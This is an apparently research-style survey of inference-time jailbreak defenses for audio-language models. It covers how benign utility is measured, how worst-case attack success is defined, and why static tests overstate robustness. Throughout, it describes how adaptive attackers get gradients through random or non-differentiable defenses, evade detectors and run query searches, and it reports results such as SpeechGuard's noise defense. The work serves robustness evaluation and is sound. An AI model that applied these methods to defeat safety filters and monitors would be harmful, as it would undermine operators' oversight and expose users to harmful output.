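# Utility and robustness of inference-time defenses for audio-language models under adaptive attack

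## What is being traded, and how it is measured

An audio-language model takes sound as input, usually with some text, and answers using a language model, the kind of system behind a text chatbot. For example, a user can speak a question to Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, or play a recording and ask what is happening in it. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with one anyway.

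An inference-time defense is usually cheaper than retraining the model. It leaves the weights unchanged and acts while the model runs, by changing the incoming audio, the prompt, the internal activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) or the output. Harmless requests pass through the same defense, and noise that disrupts a jailbreak also makes an ordinary question harder to make out. An evaluation therefore has to measure both how often attacks still succeed and how well the model still handles harmless requests, which is its benign utility.

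### One request, from microphone to answer

Suppose a user asks aloud how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt. The recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 per second. Software first turns it into a Mel-spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency bands in which each cell holds the sound's energy in one band at one moment. The Mel scale spaces the bands roughly as human hearing does. The medical speech model in *Au-M-ol* (2026) uses typical settings, with 80 bands and a 25-millisecond window that moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time, so 30 seconds of audio become an 80-by-3,000 grid.

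An audio encoder then compresses the grid into a shorter sequence of vectors. Most developers reuse the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, but *Whisper-AuT* (2026) lists Qwen3-Omni as an exception, with an encoder trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. *Qwen-Audio* (2023), which describes Qwen2-Audio's predecessor, reports that each vector covers about 40 milliseconds, so a 30-second clip produces 750 vectors. *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025), which builds a depression detector on Qwen2-Audio, reports that the model keeps this spacing, uses a grid with 128 bands, and passes the vectors to the language model Qwen2-7B.

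Between encoder and language model, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, place a third component, a projector that maps the audio vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, write the junction as

$$Z = [E_a; E_t]$$

where $E_a$ holds the audio embeddings, $E_t$ holds the embeddings of any accompanying text, and the semicolon means that one block of rows follows the other. The language model reads $Z$ and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Notice that no transcript need exist anywhere in this chain. A filter that looks for forbidden words has nothing to read unless somebody adds a speech recognizer for it.

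An inference-time defense can act at any of these points:

| Point in the chain | What a defense can do there |
|---|---|
| Waveform | Add noise, smooth or resample the sound, or block the clip after a classifier has flagged it |
| Mel-spectrogram | Add a learned pattern to chosen frequency bands |
| Text prompt | Insert a safety instruction or examples of refusals |
| Encoder and language-model layers | Shift or replace activations |
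| Answer | Check the text and withhold it |

### Attacks on the sound, attacks on the meaning

Jin and colleagues divide jailbreaks into acoustic and semantic attacks. An acoustic attack manipulates the signal, for instance by attaching a stretch of optimized noise to a spoken request. A semantic attack changes the request or the story around it, and would work much the same in writing. Optimized noise tends to depend on fine detail in the signal, so a defense that disturbs this detail can break the attack. But harmless users need their words to stay intelligible, and any processing that keeps words intelligible also preserves a misleading story.

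*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides the field more finely, into semantic, acoustic, signal and embedding layers, but it uses terms differently from Jin and colleagues. Here "acoustic" refers to the manner of speaking (accent, emotion, age, even the language), "signal" to engineered changes to the waveform, and "embedding" to attacks on internal representations.

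Changing a request's wording and changing its delivery both work as attacks on undefended models. Feng and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to ten open models. Spoken plainly, the requests got a harmful answer 7.1% of the time, and wrapping them in role-play raised that to 37.6%. Keeping the request but varying the delivery, with up to 20 versions of each, reached 45.8%, compared with 22.3% for 20 versions made with ordinary audio edits such as pitch changes or added echo. Testing a defense against only one of these kinds of attack leaves its robustness to the other unknown. *AudioGuard* (2026) similarly argues that test sets made by converting text prompts to speech hardly test a safeguard beyond what moderating the transcript would catch.

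### What the attacker knows

Papers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker can see the model's weights and "black-box" when the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. These labels usually describe access to the model, which is easily confused with knowledge of the defense. An attacker may have all of Qwen2-Audio's weights and still not know that the operator adds noise to each clip.

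An attacker with no knowledge of the defense can only mount a static attack, which is built against the undefended model and then tried on the defended one. An attacker with query access can send audio to the defended system and learn from its refusals which versions fail, without any inside information. The 20-version attacks of Feng and colleagues are a weak form of this second kind of attack. They sample the versions at random and count a success if any one gets through, so they use the defended system's responses to select the version that works.

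Full access means that the attacker has the model's weights, the defense and its settings, and can optimize the audio with the defense running. An adaptive attack is one designed or optimized against the defended model, and full access gives the attacker the most information for doing this. Few papers test adaptive attacks with full access. Jin and colleagues did so on one of their four models. Feng and colleagues list adaptive white-box attacks among the attacks they did not run.

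### Measuring what harmless users lose

The oldest measure is word error rate. A tester has the model transcribe speech and compares the result with a reference transcript:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

Jin and colleagues use 500 clips from LibriSpeech, a standard corpus of read audiobooks, on which undefended Qwen2-Audio has a word error rate of 6.85%. The measure is easy to compute, reproducible, and good at detecting damage to the audio. But it counts all words equally. If the reference is "turn the heater off at nine", hearing "on" for "off" counts as one error in six words, and so does missing "the". Audiobook narration is also easier to transcribe than a voice in a noisy kitchen. And the measure doesn't distinguish mishearing from refusing to transcribe, since a refusal also counts as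 many word errors. Jin and colleagues suspect that this explains the large increases in word error rate they saw under prompt-based defenses.

Most people want something other than transcription from a chatbot, so evaluators also score answers. *AIR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has an open-ended half, AIR-Bench-Chat, with about 2,000 questions on recordings, 800 of them on speech. The language model GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10 for usefulness, relevance, accuracy and comprehensiveness, using written information about the clip and a reference answer instead of the audio. Its scores shift with the order in which the model's answer and the reference answer appear, so Yang and colleagues score every item in both orders and take the average. When they asked people to compare pairs of models on 200 questions, GPT-4's preferences matched the human ones a little over 70% of the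 time.

That agreement is decent, but not strong enough to make much of a difference of a few tenths of a point. It was also measured with GPT-4 as the scorer, whereas Jin and colleagues, who use the 800 speech items, score them with DeepSeek-V3. In the original study, the best score on the speech items, 7.54, went to a pipeline that transcribed the audio with Whisper and passed the text to GPT-4; the best audio-language model got 7.04. A defense could therefore flatten a speaker's tone of voice and lose very little on these items. The benchmark also has no multi-turn dialogue.

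Benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses. It depends heavily on which requests the tester picks. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to expose exaggerated caution, many of which sound dangerous at first. Even with no defense, its six models refused between 3.2% and 36.8% of these prompts, so a defended model's rate means little without the undefended rate for comparison. Ordinary users' questions would presumably be refused less often.

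The results also depend on how refusals are counted. Liao and colleagues match responses against a list of refusal phrases, which can miss an unusually worded refusal, while Feng and colleagues have a language model decide whether a response is a refusal. Neither method measures the quality of an answer. Two vague sentences in reply to the coffee-stain question would not count as a refusal, and Feng and colleagues concede that their rate does not measure whether accepted answers are helpful or complete.

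Latency, the time a user waits, can be misleading because it depends on whether the model refuses. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the ten undefended models averaged 2.1 seconds on requests they all refused and 5.4 seconds on requests they all answered, mostly because refusals are short. A defense that refuses more will therefore lower average latency. Comparing latency makes sense only between requests with the same outcome, and even then, a defense can seem faster just because its answers are shorter.

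The same defense can reduce utility much more on one of these measures than on another. On Qwen2-Audio, Jin and colleagues found that a prompt containing example refusals more than doubled word error rate, to 15.83%, but lowered the judged answer score only from 6.25 to 6.16. A paper that reported only the answer score would make the defense appear to have almost no effect on utility.

### Notation for the worst case

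Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer. It also depends on the judge, the attack and the attack budget, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing all three. Liao and colleagues judge answers with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, while Jin and colleagues use a language model tuned for the task. For undefended Qwen2-Audio, Liao and colleagues report rates between 12.6% and 42.5% on three benchmarks, and Jin and colleagues report rates from 1.2% to 86.4% across six attacks.

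Let $s$ be the defense strength, the adjustable setting of a defense, such as its noise level or refusal threshold, with $s = 0$ for no defense. Let $U(s)$ be benign utility at that strength, on a scale where higher is better (one minus word error rate, say). The attack budget $B$ is what the attacker may spend: queries, optimization steps and permitted change to the audio. Write $R(a, s)$ for the attack success rate of attack $a$ against the defense at strength $s$. The worst case is then

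$$A(s, B) = \max_{a \text{ within } B} R(a, s).$$

Now take a static attack $a_0$, the best attack within $B$ against the undefended model. It is one of the attacks over which the maximum runs, so

$$R(a_0, s) \le A(s, B).$$

The two sides are equal only if the attack that was best without the defense is still among the best with it. There is no reason to expect this, since the defense was probably built to stop attacks like $a_0$. By construction, the static attack achieves worst-case success at $s = 0$, but it may achieve less than that at the defended setting. The before-and-after drop a paper reports, $R(a_0, 0) - R(a_0, s)$, is therefore at least as large as the real drop in worst-case success, and possibly much larger.

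An adaptive attack gives only a lower bound as well, since a cleverer one may exist. It is usually a tighter bound. (Strictly, all this concerns true rates. With 100 test requests and a measured rate of 10%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, and the judge makes mistakes of its own.)

Raising the budget cannot lower $A(s, B)$, because every attack possible under a smaller budget is also possible under a larger one. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, it rose from 7.1% with the plain voice alone to 45.8% with all 20 versions, including the plain voice. Two defenses are therefore comparable only when measured at the same budget.

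### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve plots $U(s)$ against $A(s, B)$ as the defense's strength $s$ increases from zero. Jin and colleagues trace a rough curve by varying the number of frequency bands their defense alters. Across five settings, attack success steadily fell and word error rate steadily rose. Most papers report only one point, so readers can't tell whether a rival defense would perform better if tuned to the same utility.

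One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both quantities and better on at least one. In the invented example below, utility is the share of harmless requests that get an acceptable answer, and all rows use the same budget and judge.

| Setting | Benign utility | Success of a static attack | Worst-case success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense X, low strength | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Defense X, high strength | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
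| Defense Y | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Under the static attack, no setting dominates any other, and a cautious operator might well pick X at high strength for its 5% attack success. In the worst-case column, however, Y has both better utility and lower attack success than X at high strength, so there is no reason to choose X at that setting. X at low strength keeps 7 points more utility than Y but has 15 points more attack success, so the choice between them depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a spoiled harmless one. Y would dominate X as a whole only if, for every setting of X, Y had a setting at least as good on both measures.

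Real comparisons are similarly mixed. Liao and colleagues compared their defense, which trains small added modules around a frozen model, with six others on Qwen2-Audio. It beat four of them on all three attack benchmarks and added fewer refusals than they did, but it does not dominate the other two, which added fewer refusals than it did. The ranking applies only to static attacks, because all three benchmarks use attacks fixed in advance, and Liao and colleagues say they did not evaluate adaptive attacks on the defense itself.

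## How an attacker adapts to a known defense

In a gradient-based attack on audio, the attacker picks a numerical score that rises as the model's answer gets closer to compliance. The attacker then computes the gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each audio sample would change that score, adjusts the samples to raise the score, and repeats. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's weights.

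Let $x$ be a recording of a harmful request, $\delta$ the change the attacker adds to it, $\Delta$ the set of changes the budget permits, $f$ the model and $L$ the attacker's score. A static attacker solves

$$\delta_0 = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f(x+\delta)\big)$$

and the evaluator then plays $x+\delta_0$ to the defended model. If the defense is a transformation $g_s$ of the incoming audio, with strength $s$, an adaptive attacker solves

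$$\delta_s = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f(g_s(x+\delta))\big).$$

The only difference is that the defense now sits inside the function being optimized. (For a defense that acts on the prompt, the activations or the answer, replace $f(g_s(\cdot))$ with the whole defended system.)

Suppose the defense is a filter that removes everything above 4 kHz. A static attack with most of its energy above 4 kHz loses that energy and probably fails. An adaptive attacker computes the gradient through the filter, which is zero above 4 kHz, so the optimization puts the whole change below 4 kHz, where the filter doesn't remove it.

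In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require that an adaptive attack come after the defender has completely specified the defense. They allow only the threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and means, to restrict the attack. Their work, like most of the method below, comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) with small changes that make a classifier err.

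### Getting a gradient through the defense

An attacker needs no special technique against a fixed, smooth transformation such as the filter, because the chain rule is enough to compute the gradient through it. The pattern that Jin and colleagues add to the spectrogram is also fixed once learned, and adding a constant doesn't obstruct the gradient.

Random defenses are more awkward. If the operator adds fresh noise to every clip, a gradient computed with one draw of the noise shows how to beat that draw, and the next draw will be different. The remedy is to optimize the average score over many draws. Writing $r$ for the random draw,

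$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(g_{s,r}(x+\delta)))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\delta L\big(f(g_{s,r_i}(x+\delta))\big).$$

The attacker needs to know the distribution of the noise but not the values it will take. Papers call this expectation over transformation.

An evaluation can overstate the robustness of a randomized defense if the attack doesn't average over the defense's random choices. Athalye and colleagues examined a defense that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they dismissed an attack over more patterns as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over fresh random draws reduced accuracy to 0%, even when it had to succeed ten times out of ten to count.

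The number of draws needed depends on the defense. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which studies image classifiers, reports that attackers typically average 10 to 30 draws, but that its own defended classifier needed about 150 before its decisions were stable enough to judge whether an attack had worked. For a chatbot, the average can understate the danger because an attacker who can resubmit a clip needs only one favorable draw. A clip that gets through 5% of the time has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries.

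Some transformations have no useful gradient at all. Quantization rounds each audio sample to one of a few permitted values, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output exactly where it was, and the gradient is zero. An unwary evaluator will see the attack stall and conclude that the model is robust. Athalye and colleagues get around this with a differentiable substitute. They run the real defense when computing the model's output, but when computing the gradient they replace it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the defense returns something close to its input, as rounding does, the substitute can be the identity function, which amounts to

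$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}.$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack takes more steps, but it generally succeeds. One test used a defense that encodes pixel values in discrete levels, which is closely related to audio quantization. The designers' own attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%. The attack with the substitute reduced it to 1%, using half the permitted change.

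Many defenses are both random and non-differentiable, so the attacker has to substitute a differentiable approximation for the non-differentiable steps and average gradients over many random draws. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) warns that evaluations of such defenses can mislead when they lack usable gradients through the whole pipeline. Readers can judge these evaluations by what was substituted and how many draws were averaged. If a paper reports neither, its adaptive attack was probably weak.

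### Fooling a detector as well as the model

A separate detector gives the attacker two jobs, since the audio must obtain a harmful answer and also pass as harmless. If $h$ is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker can combine them:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta)\big) - \lambda\, h(x+\delta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much evasion counts relative to compliance. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten image detectors by choosing a suitable score for each. A badly chosen $\lambda$, or two terms that pull against each other, can make this attack fail against a detector that gives no real protection.

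One detector for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording alone, then compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The two agree in ordinary speech but often differ in a manipulated clip. The detector's designers tried three adaptive attacks, and some clips failed to fool it even with no limit on distortion. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took that as proof of a bug, since an attacker with unlimited distortion can always succeed eventually. They rebuilt the attack to steer the full transcript toward the target phrase and the partial transcript toward the start of the same phrase. Steering the partial transcript toward the current full transcript would have set the two goals against each other. The new attack succeeded every time, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared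 with 41 when there was no detector.

The other evidence from speech recognition is slightly more favorable to defenders. *WaveGuard* (2021) transcribes a clip before and after a transformation and flags it if the transcripts differ too much. Most transformations worked well against static attacks. Some held up better than others against adaptive attacks, and *WaveGuard* contrasts this with images, where attackers had broken most transformation-based defenses. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), reviewing the same literature, notes that adaptive attacks easily bypassed the simpler transformations, and that a third group of researchers claimed a high detection rate without running an adaptive attack. These results all concern systems that output a transcript. An attacker on an audio-language model needs only some compliant answer rather than one exact string, which is presumably an easier target.

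### Search by repeated queries

An attacker who can query a model but can't access its weights can run a query search by submitting many variants of a request, keeping whichever comes closest to working, and building new variants from it. The simplest version only samples variants until one gets past the defense.

A search is adaptive if the attacker runs it on the defended system, even if the attacker doesn't know a defense exists, because every response already includes the defense's effect. If an evaluator instead searches on the undefended model and replays the successful clips against the defense, the attack is static. A complicated defense is therefore no excuse for skipping an adaptive test, since the evaluator only has to run the same search on the finished system.

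An attack is much more likely to succeed when the attacker can make many queries. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) sampled variants of harmful requests to text, image and audio models. On text, a single plain request obtained a harmful answer from Claude Sonnet 0.6% of the time, but with up to 10,000 samples per request, the attack success rate passed 50% on all eight models. On the Claude and GPT models, between 53% and 71% of the eventual successes came within the first 100 samples, so a test that stopped there would have missed 29% to 47% of them.

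Feng and colleagues tested a defensive prompt against an attack that searches over manners of speaking, with a limit of 20 tries. The prompt cut the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 9.8%, but it also raised the models' refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. The success rate at 1,000 tries is unknown, and extrapolation won't settle it, because *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success under repeated sampling on open-weight models doesn't follow a fixed power law, and that the shape of the curve at large budgets depends on the hardest prompts in the test set.

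### Three rounds of broken defenses

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses from one 2018 machine learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven seemed strong only because of obfuscated gradients. Standard attacks had stalled because the gradients were missing, random, or made uselessly large or small by many layers of computation. The researchers substituted approximations for missing gradients, averaged random ones, and used a change of variables for those that were too large or small. This broke six defenses completely and one partially. The two that survived both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, which an inference-time defense by definition cannot do.

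Designers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defense papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They then picked 13 recent defenses and broke every one, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used. The tools already existed, but the designers had often reused an adaptive attack aimed at another defense or stopped the attack too soon. On one defense that combined several classifiers, a larger step size alone cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. More steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack and adding a different kind of attack cut it to 0%. A paper's statement that it tested a defense against an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that the defense is robust. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully automate these attacks,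 since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) repeated the exercise on 12 text-only defenses for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defenses.

They used four kinds of attacker, choosing for each defense the ones they thought likeliest to work:

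- a gradient method, used on one defense only, because text comes in discrete units and gradients are unreliable there;
- reinforcement learning, in which an attacking language model proposes inputs, receives a score and updates its own weights;
- an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts;
- a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

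Ten of the 12 defenses target prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. The other two target jailbreaks. One of these, Circuit Breakers, retrains the model, and attacks against it reached a 100% success rate. The other, RPO, is an optimized safety prompt and the only jailbreak defense of the 12 that works at inference time. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time, and the gradient method succeeded 96% of the time. Among the prompt injection defenses, MetaSecAlign also relies on training, and the attack success rate against it rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

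The results for seven inference-time defenses against prompt injection depend heavily on the underlying model. "Utility" here means the share of ordinary tasks the system completes.

| Defense | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
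| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a static test there could not distinguish a good defense from a useless one. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON both looked perfect under the static attack but let most adaptive attacks through. PIGuard resisted best, but it cut the system's utility by nearly half.

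The GPT-5 Mini column fits the paper's message less neatly. Nasr and colleagues say that the prompt-based defenses add no robustness, yet Spotlighting cut the search's success there from 75% to 47%. They expect a bigger budget to close the gap, and they may well be right, since each scenario got one search of at most 800 queries and results varied a lot between runs. But they didn't run it. (The tests used about 80 scenarios, so differences of a few points mean little, and the Protect AI figures leave out tasks that its redactions made impossible.)

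On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the participants because it combines the results of hundreds of people but counts only one run of the search. However, the best single participant also did better than the search, with 75%.

How much of this carries over to audio probably depends on the attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that audio is more like images than text is, because audio and images are both long lists of nearly continuous numbers. The image results are therefore the better guide to acoustic attacks, where gradients work. Semantic attacks are much closer to what Nasr and colleagues tested.

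### Signs of a weak adaptive test

An adaptive attack can fail because the defense works or because the attack itself is flawed. Several checks help distinguish these cases, and most come from the lists in Athalye et al. and Carlini et al.

If an adaptive attack does worse than the static one, the optimization went wrong, because the attacker could have used the static attack. By the same logic, an attacker with access to the model's weights should do at least as well as one without it. In its original paper, a version of the pixel-encoding defense that was also trained on adversarial examples failed this check. Its accuracy was 80% under the designers' full-access attack but 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues' attack later reduced its accuracy to 30%.

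It helps to compare attacks request by request. Let $r_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ works on request $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a r_i(a) \;\ge\; \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(a).$$

Two attacks that each succeed on 30% of requests may succeed on different requests, so an attacker who can run both may succeed on as many as 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this combined rate, which counts a request as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks works on it.

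Attack success should also rise when the attacker can change the audio more. If it stays flat, something is blocking the attack. With more optimization steps, success should rise and eventually level off. If doubling the steps still raises success, the attack hasn't finished and the reported rate is too low.

An attacker who can change a classifier's input without limit should succeed 100% of the time, since they can replace the input altogether. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defense whose paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a distortion large enough to turn any picture solid gray. Its designers had cited this curve of accuracy against distortion as evidence of genuine robustness. A stronger attack cut accuracy to under 5% at a small distortion where the paper had claimed 57%.

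For jailbreaks of an audio-language model, failure at this last check, with unlimited change allowed, is a strong warning of error but not quite the proof it is for a classifier. A speech recognizer will output any phrase if somebody records it, but there may be no sound that makes a given chatbot comply. A filter that blocks every answer, for example, would defeat even an unlimited attacker. A safer check to run alongside this one is to weaken the defense. At $s = 0$ the adaptive attack should match the static one, and it should succeed easily against a random defense frozen at a single draw. If it fails even then, the defense can't be the reason.

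Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test whether an attack is strong enough by planting a weakness in the defended classifier. They replace only its last layer, training the new one to separate inputs near the original from inputs at the edge of the permitted change. The edge inputs are then guaranteed to be adversarial examples, so a competent attack should find one. The attacks used in the defenses' original evaluations failed this test for 11 of 13 published defenses. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and stronger attacks broke the remaining two.

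For detectors, an additional test requires the attack to find an input that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the ordinary test by luck, but it will fail this one. A model that writes free text would need its own version of the test, because the construction relies on a classifier's last layer. Passing also doesn't prove that a defense works. Carlini and colleagues caution that a useless defense could satisfy every item on their checklist.

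### Is full knowledge realistic?

Someone who runs a closed voice assistant might object that this kind of attacker doesn't exist, because outsiders can't see the weights, don't know which defense is running and can't compute gradients. Researchers in neighboring fields raise the same objection. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) observes that studies that assume an attacker with full access dominate the literature, while attacks on real systems usually come from outsiders, who must get past the whole pipeline and not just the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection.

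The objection is partly right. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicized incidents and concludes that full access is a serious worry mainly when thieves have already taken the data or when the model ships to users, who can take it apart. But the second condition applies to much of the audio field. Anyone can download Qwen2-Audio, so someone attacking a service built on it already has access to everything except the defense.

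Security engineers assume that the attacker knows a defense's design, because designs leak and outsiders can often infer them. This rule is known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, as long as they are easy to replace and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. Random noise generated separately for each clip meets these conditions, but a fixed secret pattern used on every clip may not.

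Unlike a researcher with a downloaded model, the operator of a closed service can limit how many queries an attacker makes. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 13 queries with no defense and 46 with PIGuard. The extra queries are a modest obstacle, but an operator could make them a larger one by suspending accounts after repeated flagged requests. The search also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a closed service would hide, so its results may somewhat understate how well detectors would work in that setting.

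Evaluations should report the attack success rate separately for each level of attacker knowledge, with the budget for each, so that readers can use the one that matches their situation. Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search with query access but no knowledge of the defense reached 76%, and one whose attacker had read the MELON paper and its implementation reached 95%. For an operator who believes that outsiders will never learn about the defense, the relevant figure is 76%, because outsiders can still send queries.

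## Adding noise to the audio or filtering it

The simplest way to defend an audio-language model is to change the sound before the model receives it. An operator can add random noise, average neighboring samples, resample the clip or run it through a denoiser. Each method relies on speech withstanding these changes better than an optimized perturbation does.

### Why noise can break an attack and spare the words

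Speech is redundant, so a little noise rarely turns one vowel into another. A vowel lasts around a tenth of a second, which is more than a thousand samples, and its energy spreads over many cells of the spectrogram. Weak, high-pitched consonants such as "s" and "f" degrade at lower noise levels.

An optimized perturbation consists of thousands of tiny adjustments computed for one recording and one model. It works only if the model responds to them as it did during the optimization, and random noise changes that response.

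The signal-to-noise ratio sets the strength of the defense. If $x_i$ are the speech samples and $n_i$ the noise samples,

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i n_i^2} \text{ decibels (dB)}.$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 dB, the speech has a million times the energy of the noise, and at 24 dB it has about 250 times. A lower ratio means more noise and so a higher defense strength $s$. The signal-to-perturbation ratio measures how faint an attack is by comparing the speech with the attacker's change instead of the noise.

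### SpeechGuard

Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this defense in *SpeechGuard*, using four models they had built at Amazon. Each model joined a speech encoder to one of two language models, Flan-T5-XL or Mistral-7B. The test set was 360 recordings of people reading 180 harmful questions aloud. A gradient-based attack altered each recording for at most 100 steps, with no limit on loudness, and stopped at the first harmful answer. Claude 2.1 judged the answers, which counted only if they were both unsafe and relevant to the question.

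The static attack fared badly against noise. The table gives its success rate at each signal-to-noise ratio.

| Model | No defense | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| S-FlanT5, speech-recognition pre-training | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| S-Mistral, speech-recognition pre-training | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
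| S-Mistral-FT, speech-recognition pre-training | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Peri and colleagues' explanation that the noise drowns out the perturbation doesn't quite fit the 60 dB column. Their perturbations averaged 62 to 68 dB below the speech, so noise at 60 dB had only a few times the perturbation's energy. Random noise also mostly cancels itself out. If the attacker's score depended linearly on the audio, noise on a five-second clip (80,000 samples) would move the score only about 1/280 as far as a well-aimed perturbation of equal energy.

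A likelier explanation is that these attacks only barely succeeded. They stopped optimizing at the first harmful answer, so almost any disturbance to the finished clips would probably change the response. If so, an attacker who kept optimizing past that point might overcome weak noise without knowing it was there.

The noise can also cause harmful answers by itself. Peri and colleagues added random noise to the harmful questions without any attack, and counted a success if any of three tries produced a harmful answer. Their own models gave harmful answers up to 7.3% of the time. The public model SpeechGPT did so about 20% of the time, more often than under perturbations transferred from other models. Some of the 2% that remains at 24 dB may therefore come from the defense rather than the attack.

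Peri and colleagues then let the attacker optimize with the defense running. They did this for one model, S-FlanT5 with speech-recognition pre-training, with noise at 24 dB:

| Attack on this model | Attack success rate | Signal-to-perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.9% | 60 dB |
| Noise at 24 dB, static attack | 2.5% | – |
| Noise at 24 dB, adaptive attack | 68.2% | 10 dB |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 95.2% for the same undefended model.)

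The defense blocked nearly all attacks in the static test, but two thirds of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The worst-case success rate is probably higher, because the rate was still rising when the attack ran out of steps. About 60% of attacks had worked by step 50 and 68% by step 100, and Peri and colleagues concede that a larger budget could raise the rate. They also don't report averaging the gradient over several noise draws, which is the standard way to attack a randomized defense.

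What the noise clearly did was force the attacker to be louder. At 10 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's energy and about 25 times the energy of the defensive noise, so a listener would easily hear it. Whether this helps depends on who the attacker is. Somebody who hides a command in a video needs it to go unnoticed. A user trying to jailbreak their own assistant has nobody to hide from, and for that user loudness costs nothing. (Nor is 10 dB necessarily the quietest attack that would work, since Peri and colleagues used a larger step size against the defense and put no penalty on loudness.)

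To measure how much the defenses reduced helpfulness for harmless users, they asked three of the models 100 ordinary spoken questions and used the judge to label each answer as helpful or not.

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5, speech-recognition pre-training | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| S-Mistral | 79% | 70% | 71% |
| S-Mistral-FT | 81% | 73% | 69% |

With 100 questions, each of these rates has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so a single drop is weak evidence, but all six changes are drops. The paper calls the effect on utility minimal, which seems to understate it, since S-FlanT5 lost more than a quarter of its helpful answers at 30 dB.

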